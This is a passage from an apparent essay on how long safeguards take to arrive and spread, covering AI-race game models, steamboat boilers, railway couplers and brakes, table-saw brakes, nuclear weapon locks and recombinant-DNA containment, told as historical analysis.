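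Greater danger can make competing developers more careful, because they also lose from a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each develop either safely or unsafely, and consistently unsafe development carries a risk p of losing everything. The only stable outcome is for both players to develop unsafely if p is below 0.515, and for both to develop safely if p is above 0.921. In between, each player does best by copying the other. At p = 0.7, two safe players earn 59 each, and one who switches to unsafe development expects only about 36. Two unsafe players earn about 20 each, but one who switches to safe development alone gets only 5.4, so neither will switch first, although both would gain by switching together. In this middle range, an agreement to develop safely could hold without much enforcement,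 but below it an agreement would need penalties.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar pattern in a race that unfolds over time. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, with the firms' top speed set at 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Keeping pace with safety knowledge is at least as profitable for the two firms together as racing for ever when

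effective risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that firms give up by holding back. If α − β is 10 per cent and safety knowledge moves at half the top speed, the risk must be at least 5 per cent a year before restraint is profitable, even for firms that could trust each other completely. This calculation includes only the firms' own profits, so the public might want restraint at a much lower risk.

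When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind studied, in which each firm responds only to the current state of the race. When the risk is intermediate, both racing and restraint are possible, and when it is high, the firms no longer race without limit. Faster progress in safety knowledge makes restraint easier to sustain, because the firms give up less by waiting for it. But it does not guarantee restraint, since in one version of the model firms may race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can.

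The firms in this model do not pay for safety research, so its lesson is mainly for governments and others who do. Research that raises the level of capability people can handle safely supports restraint. A safeguard that only makes it less dangerous to exceed that level lowers the risk at any given speed but also weakens the firms' reason to slow down. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, one of them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and the temptation to break away grows with how long it can stay hidden.

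## Case histories of boilers, trains and table saws

Working safeguards for steam boilers, trains and table saws existed many years before most owners used them. Cost was always part of the reason for the delay, but the main obstacle differed for each technology.

### Steamboat boilers

A boiler explodes when the pressure of the steam inside exceeds what its iron can withstand. The steamboats that opened the western rivers of the United States to trade had iron boilers about a metre across, with wide tubes called flues that carried hot gases through the water. The water kept the flues cool enough to stay strong. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that most explosions happened at or near a dock because the pump that supplied the boilers with water ran off the main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning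 to save time on departure. As the water boiled away, the iron it had covered overheated and weakened.

Two boiler safeguards existed before regular steamboat services began in America in 1807. The safety valve, a weighted lid that lifts when the pressure gets too high, dates from about 1680. Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, invented the fusible plug in 1803, according to the hobby magazine Steam Traction. The plug is a piece of soft metal that melts and lets the steam escape if the boiler gets too hot. But a crew that wanted more speed could hold the safety valve shut. *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) repeats a period account of a captain who jumped onto the valve during a race and swore to win or blow up.

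Engineers had an answer to tampering by 1824, when a committee set up by the city of Philadelphia recommended two French precautions, a locked second safety valve and a pressure test. In the test, an inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps in more until the pressure is well above the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler splits without exploding. The committee could only advise, and the state legislature did not enact its recommendations.

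Between 1825 and 1852, the risk of dying in a boiler explosion per mile travelled on the rivers fell by four-fifths, but the total distance people travelled grew fortyfold. The figures in Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions killed about 30 people in 1825 and 238 in 1852.

*Gently Down the Stream* (2002) attributes Congress's slowness to opposition from boat owners, disagreement about what caused explosions, and doubts about its power to interfere with private property. Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. In 1830 the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate, in what historians regard as the first federal research grant. The institute's team blew up boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden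 rise in pressure. But the separate edition of its report ran to only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the report in one of his own, which had a print run of 10,000.

### Why the first law failed and the second worked

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months but prescribed no test. The inspector only had to state his opinion that the boiler was sound. His only pay for the work was five dollars from the boat's owner, so he had little reason to be strict. The act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which released steam but did not replace the water.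 An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid.

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress required inspectors of passenger boats to test every boiler each year instead of relying on opinion. They had to test high-pressure boilers at one and a half times their working pressure, and a new high-pressure boiler of the standard size could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. Owners had to fit fusible metal and a water supply that kept the flues covered whether or not the boat was moving. Engineers needed a yearly licence, and anyone who weighed down a safety valve risked a $200 fine and eighteen months in prison. Nine supervising inspectors on government salaries oversaw the local inspectors, and a boat that did not comply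 could not get papers.

The table gives simple averages of the yearly rates in Langlois and colleagues.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837 | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate had been falling steeply since the 1820s, as boilermakers and crews improved their work by trial and error. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend and for the age and crowding of the boats, they could not detect an effect of the 1838 act, although these averages alone suggest that it cut explosions by three-quarters. They did detect an effect of the 1852 act, with explosions from 1853 to 1860 more than 60 per cent below the level expected from the earlier trend.

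The benefit shrank from 77 per cent in 1853 to 42 per cent in 1860, because the predicted rate was falling by about an eighth each year. If that fall had continued, the boats would have reached the 1853 rate in about 1864 without the law, so the act brought the improvement forward by roughly eleven years. Some of the improvement may have come from a new feed pump that worked while the boat was docked, which was already spreading before the act required a constant water supply. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have improved safety more than the regulations did.

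The government promoted one device that failed, a "safety guard" built by the Pittsburgh inventor Cadwallader Evans. It used a fusible alloy to warn the engineer of dangerous heat. Bernhardt writes that the Treasury had it on hundreds of boats by 1855, although it apparently didn't work well and chemists struggled to make an alloy that melted at a predictable temperature. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and resented a machine that overrode their judgement, and some tied the guards down. By the early 1860s the engineers' resistance had ended the guard's use.

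Ordinary fusible plugs stayed in use, but many of them did not work in 1914, 62 years after they became compulsory. An investigation that year found that impure tin could oxidise within four to twelve months, after which a plug might not melt even at 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit, according to Steam Traction.

### Insurers and the engineers' code

The steamboat laws did not cover factories. By 1890 the United States had some 100,000 boilers in service, and more than 2,000 had exploded in the previous decade, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. That is at least one explosion a year for every 500 boilers. In 1880 alone, 170 explosions killed 259 people and injured 555, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881.

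Insurance companies took on the job of inspecting boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, opened in 1866 on the idea that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and guarantee the quality of the inspection. It could serve as a guarantee because Hartford had to pay for the damage if a boiler it had approved blew up, whereas an inspector under the 1838 act lost nothing.

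*Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, which Fitch wrote for the fiftieth anniversary of the business in America, reports that about half of all premium income went to inspection. Cutting inspection spending risked a proportionally larger rise in losses. In the early years the company also charged more for higher pressure. Insuring a plant for $4,000 cost $40 a year at 80 pounds per square inch and up to $60 above that, so an owner who wanted more power from the same boiler paid something for the extra danger. From 1906 to 1915, inspectors found 1.69 million defects, of which 184,240 were dangerous.

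Nobody knows how many of those defects would have caused an explosion. Insurance also protected only people near an insured boiler. Railways left most of their locomotive boilers uninsured, and Fitch noted that explosions of these boilers seemed to decrease only after the federal government began regulating their design and inspection.

In March 1905 an old boiler in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules, which were published in 1908. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee to write a code that other states could use. Some boiler makers objected to limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules. But a shared code would also help manufacturers, who had been stocking different materials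 to suit each state's specifications. The society published its code in 1915, and most states and Canadian provinces later made it law, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

### Couplers and air brakes on the railways

Two routine jobs injured crews on American freight trains. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them as one rolled towards the other, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped in a pin to hold it. If he misjudged the timing, the cars crushed his hand or body. To slow the train, brakemen ran along the roofs and turned a wheel on each car, often in the dark or on ice.

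Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873 that works like two half-closed hands. When the cars meet, a hinged knuckle on each coupler swings shut around the other and a lock drops into place. To separate the cars, a worker pulls a lever at the side.

George Westinghouse's first air brake, introduced in 1869, sent compressed air from the locomotive down a pipe to push the brakes on. If a hose burst, the train had no brakes. In his automatic brake of 1872, a loss of pressure applies the brakes. The locomotive keeps the pipe full of compressed air, which also fills a tank on each car. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, its pressure falls below the tank's, and a valve on the car releases air from the tank to press the brakes against the wheels. A leak has the same effect, so if the train breaks in two and the hoses part, both halves stop.

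Passenger railroads adopted the brake quickly, but it was less suitable for long freight trains. In trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887, the brakes at the front of fifty-car trains gripped much earlier than those at the rear, so the rear cars slammed into the ones ahead. In 1887 Westinghouse redesigned the valve so that each car released some air from the brake pipe, which passed the pressure drop along the train much faster. For freight trains, 1887 is a fairer date than 1872 for when the brake became a working safeguard.

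A railway could not get the full benefit of either device by fitting it only to its own cars, because freight cars travelled all over the country and one train mixed cars from many companies. Inventors had patented thousands of couplers, and most would not lock with one another. Even a single design works only if both cars in a pair have it. If a quarter of all cars have the coupler and trains mix them at random, both cars will have it in only about 6 per cent of pairs. That rises to 25 per cent when half the cars have it and 81 per cent when nine-tenths do. During the changeover, a brakeman might have to join a new coupler to an old one with a link and pin, which could be more dangerous than joining two old ones.

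A car without an air pipe cut off the air brakes on every car behind it. Crews could avoid this by gathering the equipped cars behind the locomotive, but that took extra shunting. Each company therefore paid the whole cost of fitting its cars but shared the benefit with its rivals. It also avoided much of the cost of injuries, because courts usually held that a railway worker had accepted the risks of the job.

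The Master Car Builders' Association, a body of railway engineers, adopted the Janney type of coupler as its standard in 1887. Janney gave up his patent rights to the shape of the surfaces that had to fit together, so other manufacturers could make couplers that locked with his. Companies did not have to buy the standard coupler, and in 1893 only about a quarter of cars had an automatic one.

The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 gave railroads until January 1898 to fit automatic couplers to every car in interstate traffic and to put enough air-braked cars in every train for the driver to control its speed without brakemen. Under the act, a worker hurt by an unlawful car no longer counted as having accepted the risk. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, later extended the deadline to August 1900.

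By the middle of 1900, more than nine-tenths of cars and locomotives had the coupler but only about two-thirds had the brake. The law required couplers on every car but only "enough" brakes. In 1903 Congress required working air brakes on at least half the cars in each train, and the commission raised this minimum in steps to 85 per cent by 1911.

Coupling accidents killed 433 railway workers in 1893 and injured more than 11,000. In 1902 they killed fewer than 200 and injured fewer than 3,000, although the workforce had grown by about a third. The timing and the type of accident both suggest that the coupler caused the decline. Yet total deaths of railway workers on the job rose from about 2,700 to nearly 3,000. Better brakes allowed companies to run longer, heavier and faster trains, which probably offset some of the safety the brakes provided.

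### The table-saw brake

A table saw's blade sticks up through a slot in a table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. Blades injure an estimated 54,850 Americans a year, including 4,000 who lose a finger or other body part, at a cost of more than $4 billion. These figures come from the National Consumers League, which campaigns for a compulsory safeguard, as reported in Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

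Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saw blades in 1999. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Skin draws off more of the signal than dry wood does, and when a circuit detects the drop, a spring drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within a few thousandths of a second, and its momentum pulls it below the table. The user typically gets a nick. Each stop ruins the brake cartridge and often the blade, and wet wood can also trigger the brake.

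Gass and his partners first tried to license the brake to established manufacturers. In April 2003 they petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on all table saws (CPSC, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, 2017). Their company, SawStop, began selling its own saws in 2004. The CPSC opened a rulemaking in October 2011 and received about 1,600 comments (Federal Register, 2023).

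The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a rule for table saws in May 2017. It had preliminarily concluded that the blade guards already required by the industry's voluntary standard did not adequately address injuries from contact with the blade. Under the proposed rule, when a test probe standing in for a finger approached the blade at one metre per second, the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. A hand moving at that speed travels 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 thousandths of a second, so the saw would have about that long to react.

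The rule set a level of performance and let manufacturers choose the device, but patents limited their options. Bosch brought out a saw in 2016 that dropped the blade without ruining it, and the US International Trade Commission barred its import the next year for infringing SawStop's patents. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up one important patent if the rule took effect. That did not satisfy the manufacturers' lobby, the Power Tool Institute. Its *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* points out that in May 2024 SawStop sued Felder, whose technology the CPSC had cited as an alternative, and argues that another patent, due to expire in 2026, might cover almost any saw that uses the blade's momentum to retract it.

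The institute's members had an interest in avoiding the rule, but the suits against Bosch and Felder support the institute's complaint. A requirement that only one company can meet gives that company control over the price. Janney's concession on couplers had removed this problem for the railways before Congress acted. A government could do the same by buying the patents, or by adopting the rule only if the patent holder agrees to license them at a fixed price.

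The parties also disputed the cost. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, called the commission's analysis of the effects on small firms deficient. By the league's figures, the average injury costs about $73,000, so a brake that added $300 to the price of a saw would be worth its cost if it prevented one injury for every 240 or so saws over their working lives. That figure favours the brake, but the buyer of a cheap saw pays the $300 for certain and may doubt that the accident will ever happen.

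The commission announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule, as Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reported. Its chairman said rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition were no longer priorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and any future rule would need a new proposal, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The 2003 petition has therefore produced no federal requirement for the brake.

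If the league's yearly figure held throughout, blades injured about 1.2 million people between the petition and the withdrawal. A prompt rule would have prevented only some of these injuries, because it would have applied only to new saws.

### How long each lag lasted

The dates in the table are approximate, and the first column of dates marks when the hazard came into regular use.

| Safeguard | Hazard in use | Safeguard works | On nearly every unit | Invention lag | Adoption lag |
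|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure tests and locked valves, passenger steamboats | 1807 | By 1824 | Mid-1850s | 17 years at most | About 30 years |
| Pressure tests and locked valves, factory boilers | About 1800 | By 1824 | After 1915 | 24 years at most | More than 90 years |
| Automatic coupler | 1830 | 1873 | 1900 | 43 years | 27 years |
| Automatic air brake, freight trains | 1830 | 1887 | About 1910 | 57 years | About 23 years |
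| Table-saw brake | 19th century | 1999 | Not yet | About a century or more | 27 years so far |

The saw brake has the longest invention lag, but little of it was avoidable, because the brake needs fast, cheap electronics that nobody had for most of that time. The delay in testing boilers is harder to excuse. The Philadelphia committee's proposals needed only a pump and a lock, and factories went without a general requirement for most of a century after such rules had proved workable on steamboats.

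The choice of these dates depends on hindsight. An engineer in 1850 could not have known that the pressure test would last and the Evans guard would not. Counting from the guard, or from Trevithick's plug, would give a different lag for the same boilers. The causes are also uncertain, because only the steamboat figures come with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the law, and better pumps and gauges spread on steamboats at about the same time as that law.

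Cases like these also leave out hazards that still have no safeguard. Suppose five hazards appear in the same year. Three get a safeguard, after 10, 20 and 30 years, and the other two still have none after 60. A historian who studies only the first three will report an average invention lag of 20 years. The true average for all five is at least 36 years, and it keeps growing until the last two get safeguards. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because historians rarely study safeguards that arrived before anybody got hurt.

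Failed safeguards are hard to find for a similar reason. Bernhardt could reconstruct the history of the Evans guard only because the National Archives holds many letters from the engineers' quarrel with the Treasury.

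## Case histories of nuclear weapon locks and weakened laboratory bacteria

Private owners decided how quickly boilers, railway cars and saws became safer, and governments could only press them to act. Governments own nuclear weapons, and in 1974 only a few laboratories could move genes between species, so the people in charge of either hazard could have held it back until a safeguard was ready. The biologists largely did so, but the American government fitted locks to weapons that were already on alert.

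### What a permissive action link does

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It is a switch in the arming circuit that stays open until somebody enters the right code. Soldiers, allies or thieves who have the weapon but don't know the code can't arm it unless they defeat the lock.

Design against accidental detonation deals with crashes, fires and stray currents. One common device is a switch that closes only when it senses the acceleration of a real flight, so a warhead that falls off a truck stays unarmed. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) explains why Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, used separate hardware and separate teams for safety switches and coded switches. One switch cannot do both jobs well, because a safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the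 target, while a coded switch should close soon after the order arrives, so that the forces are ready to act.

The lock nevertheless grew out of work on accidents. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. It suited demolition charges, which soldiers place by hand and which therefore have no flight for a sensor to detect. In 1960 Sandia staff described the switch to Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. That December Agnew toured Europe with the congressional committee on atomic energy, whose members came home critical of the loose American control over weapons assigned to allied forces. Agnew saw that a coded switch would let the allies keep the weapons nearby without being able to use them.

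Measured from the first bomb in 1945, the invention lag was about fifteen years or more. But early bombs needed a lock less, because their nuclear material came in a separate capsule that someone had to insert. Weapons with the material sealed inside entered the stockpile in 1957, and wider deployment to Europe began in 1960. The lock's invention therefore lagged the hazard it was meant to control by only a few years.

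### Kennedy's order and the decades of fitting

President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. The pause kept exposure from growing, but the weapons already in Europe stayed there.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four things a lock might do, in order of technical difficulty:

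- stop a deranged individual
- satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
- keep the weapon useless to a group or country that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing precautions gave some protection against a deranged individual. Stopping a thief who had plenty of time would require a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with, and nobody had developed one. He admitted that the available locks left "something to be desired", but thought they were good enough to start with.

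The cheapest plan covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert, and would have taken until June 1963. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest plan, which covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces. Wiesner's memo put its cost at $23.4 million and its completion in August 1964. Bombs that could not take the new switch would get a mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket. No suitable lock existed for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for front-line infantry.

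Work in Europe went quickly. Stevens recalls that conversion kits reached Air Force missile units about seven months after funding became available, and in March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Work elsewhere was slow. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on long-range missiles in the United States until a feasibility report was ready. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some short-range weapons still had no permissive action link, and fitting them took two more years. In 1981 just over half of all American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks. The navy finished last, in 1996 or 1997, about 35 years after Kennedy's order.

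### Why the armed forces resisted

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe an "always/never dilemma". Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. A lock helps with "never" but makes "always" harder to guarantee, because a locked weapon can't be used if the code is missing.

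The conflict was sharper because presidents from Eisenhower to Ford had given as many as seven senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if Washington could not respond. To act on that permission, a commander had to hold everything needed for a launch, including the codes, so a lock whose code only the president could release would have made the permission useless.

Wiesner had tried to meet these worries by arguing that the device was too simple to make the weapon less reliable, and that commanders could hold the code at any level they liked. In an emergency, they could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, making the weapon as ready as an unlocked one. This flexibility made the lock easier to accept, but it also let the military cancel most of the lock's effect without removing any hardware.

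Some of the resistance was about trust. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took his order as an insult. According to Stevens, the services insisted on renaming the lock from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". The batteries and chargers for the first locks proved unreliable, which confirmed the suspicion that civilians had forced poor equipment on soldiers. Safety switches, which engineers had nicknamed "goofproofers", met the same reaction, and an Air Force officer told Sandia that his service had no goofs.

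Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that the locks helped the military by making it less dangerous to station weapons near the West German border, where Soviet troops might overrun them. Like better train brakes, the locks allowed people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Bellovin also claims that the locks had nothing to do with America's own launch officers, but this is too strong, since Wiesner's list included both deranged individuals and unauthorised use by "our own" forces.

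### The code of eight zeros

Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a Minuteman missile launch officer, according to the National Park Service. In 2004 he wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set their unlocking code to eight zeros to get around the safeguard. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had ordered the locks, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him, according to Blair's column, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*.

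Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force told Congress nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the June 1973 edition, a photograph shows the panel's eight code wheels at zero, and the text gives 00000000 as the normal setting. The launch checklist has no step for entering a different code, so crews only had to turn a switch beside the wheels. The March 1978 edition has a new panel and adds a step in which the crew enters an unlocking code that arrives with the launch order.

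Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. The command wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it had to prevent the other from launching alone. This meant "removing the launch enable code" from the control centre, so the code must have been there before.

These documents support the substance of Blair's claim for the 1970s. The crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, and the code in front of them was a row of zeros. The denial may be literally true in the sense that no crew ever launched a Minuteman in war, but it is misleading about the safeguard. Blair's evidence for the 1960s is weaker because it rests on crew members' memories and the absence of unlocking codes from the earlier manuals. The manuals also do not show that anyone chose zeros to defy McNamara.

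The missiles still had some protection despite the zeros, because two officers had to turn two keys, several metres apart, within seconds of each other. Bellovin has read, however, that every launch officer worked out how to turn both with a spoon and a piece of string. The panel controlled the missile's launch, whereas a permissive action link is inside the warhead, so the story doesn't show that the locks on weapons in Europe were useless.

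The Minuteman case shows that a count of installed safeguards can be misleading. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles from 1967. If the crews knew the code for the next ten years, the force accumulated about 10,000 missile-years of exposure, while an inventory would have listed every missile as locked. Bellovin credits Blair's warnings to Congress for the change that made the lock work, but according to the official history, the Air Force had its own reasons. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and the remaining officers needed rest.

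### Safeguards that arrive late

Sandberg cites the zeros to support his claim that safety technologies often become "impotent" when added late, because earlier choices have already shaped the project. He thinks this is even truer of the organisation around a technology than of the hardware.

Stevens's history describes a version of the B61 bomb with a modern safety switch that needed a special signal from the aircraft. The ageing F-4 fighters that carried it in Europe could not send the signal in flight. The loading crew could have sent it on the ground at the last practicable moment, as Stevens urged, but the Air Force chose to bypass the switch when loading the bomb. The bombs then stood on alert with one of their two main protections against accidental detonation disabled.

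In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs, neither of which exploded. Sandia had already designed a modification to make such bombs respond better to an accident, and the kits were available, but the Air Force had not yet fitted them. After the crash it took that type of bomb off alert until the kits were installed. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether units installed such kits promptly, and the next routine safety review might be years away.

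The 1852 steamboat act showed that a late safeguard can work, but government inspectors enforced that act. On Minuteman, the organisation that disliked the lock also chose the code. Once that organisation changed its mind, a new panel was enough to fix the problem, fifteen years after the missile entered service. This suggests that a late safeguard is weakest when the people it inconveniences can switch it off without anyone else noticing.

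### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a bacterium and one of its viruses. Berg had planned to put such DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped the plan after colleagues warned that the monkey virus could cause tumours in rodents and that the bacteria might escape. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that *E. coli* would accept and copy joined DNA, using a method that many laboratories could soon follow.

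In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics that they did not naturally have. The other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anybody knows, laboratories around the world complied.

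About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger, but that researchers should still not attempt a few of the most dangerous experiments. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. The British biologist Sydney Brenner also argued for biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory. If a technician spilled or swallowed the bacteria, they would die and the foreign DNA would be lost with them.

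The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. They required certain experiments to use a disabled strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory.

### A bacterium that could live only in a laboratory

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first strain to meet that standard. He began with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, and made it depend on chemicals it could get only from an experimenter. One mutation left it unable to make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall that human tissue does not contain. Without the acid, a growing cell bursts. A second mutation made it dependent on thymine, which it needs to copy its DNA. Others made it sensitive to bile,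 which is present in the gut.

Some people at Asilomar had expected a suitable strain within weeks or months. But in early tests some of the cells that should have burst survived because they produced a slimy coating that held them together, so Curtiss had to disable the coating as well. The original application for his patent, *Modified Microorganisms and Method of Preparing and Using Same*, dates from 27 September 1976, nineteen months after the conference. He called the strain χ1776, in honour of the bicentenary of American independence, and the NIH approved it around the end of that year.

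Bacteria can lose a weakness by mutating again. In χ1776, something like one cell in 10 million to one in a billion regained its resistance to bile. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so between 1,000 and 100,000 of them might do so. Several independent weaknesses make escape much less likely, since a cell must overcome them all:

chance of overcoming two weaknesses = p₁ × p₂.

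If each chance is one in 100 million, a litre would contain an average of 0.0001 cells that had overcome both. For the same reason, the design rules in *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, the patent from the 1976 application, favour deleting a whole gene or putting two mutations in the same function.

The strain worked as a safeguard, but researchers found it slow and difficult to work with, probably because it was designed to die easily. A Harvard group still used it in 1978 to produce a precursor of rat insulin. Researchers have since proposed more thorough methods of containment. Sandberg mentions organisms with a different genetic code, whose genes would be useless to ordinary organisms.

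### How the pause limited exposure

The invention lag was about three years, from the 1973 experiments to a working strain in 1976. The pause did nothing to shorten it. But for the experiments that required χ1776, very few laboratories were exposing anyone to the hazard in the meantime. Suppose that 20 laboratories would otherwise have started such work in mid-1974 and that the number would have doubled every year. By the end of 1976 they would have accumulated

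20 + 40 + (½ × 80) = 100 laboratory-years

of exposure. The real figure was close to zero. Less dangerous experiments continued under physical precautions, so biologists went on learning the techniques.

The formal pause lasted only about seven months, until Asilomar. After that, researchers waited because the NIH could withdraw their grants and because their colleagues would read about anything they did. But in early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for foreign DNA before the NIH had approved it, then destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved one. Companies without federal grants did not have to follow the NIH guidelines.

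### Was the danger real?

Critics say that Asilomar delayed useful research to prevent a danger that hardly existed. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic, whatever DNA people put into it. In NIH experiments published in 1979, bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Ordinary K-12 attaches poorly to the gut because its outer membrane is damaged, according to the University of Georgia's *Escherichia coli strains and the NIH Guidelines*. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and work with such strains is now usually exempt, with only the lowest level of physical containment recommended, according to the University of South Carolina's *E. coli strains and the NIH Guidelines*.

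Berg and another organiser, Maxine Singer, replied twenty years later that nobody could have known this in 1974. Biologists had since done millions of experiments without a known case of harm to public health, but they had to do some of them before they could say so. I accept that as a defence of the decision, but it is a poor defence of the strain, because laboratories went back to ordinary K-12 and still had no disaster. χ1776 therefore probably prevented little harm.

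The case for the pause is stronger. The pause delayed some researchers by a year or two, and the NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit would require.

A more lasting criticism is that the Asilomar organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda, along with most ethical questions. Weakened bacteria protect against laboratory accidents, but someone who wants to cause an epidemic will choose a strain that hasn't been weakened. The Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme at the time and later used genetic engineering in it. Defenders of Asilomar reply that four days were barely enough to deal with accidents, that biologists had no special competence in arms control, and that a treaty banning biological weapons already existed. These are fair reasons for keeping the meeting narrow, but they don't explain why no comparable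 effort on misuse followed. Safeguards against misuse, such as the screening of DNA orders, came decades later.

Other critics objected that scientists were making public policy among themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It lifted the ban the next year after a panel of residents studied the matter.

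### Why the biologists moved faster

| Safeguard | Hazard in use | Safeguard works | On nearly every unit | Invention lag | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks on American nuclear weapons | 1945 (sealed weapons, 1957) | By 1962 | 1996 or 1997 | 17 years at most (5 for sealed weapons) | About 35 years |
| Disabled bacteria for riskier DNA experiments | 1973 | 1976 | 1976–77, until the NIH relaxed its rules | About 3 years | Under a year |

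The number of actors does not explain the difference, since one president commanded all the American weapons while the biologists worked in many countries under no common authority. Sandberg observes that bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and attractive, which describes recombinant DNA fairly well. But he finds that restraining research is easier than restraining use, because researchers work openly and depend on grants and reputation.

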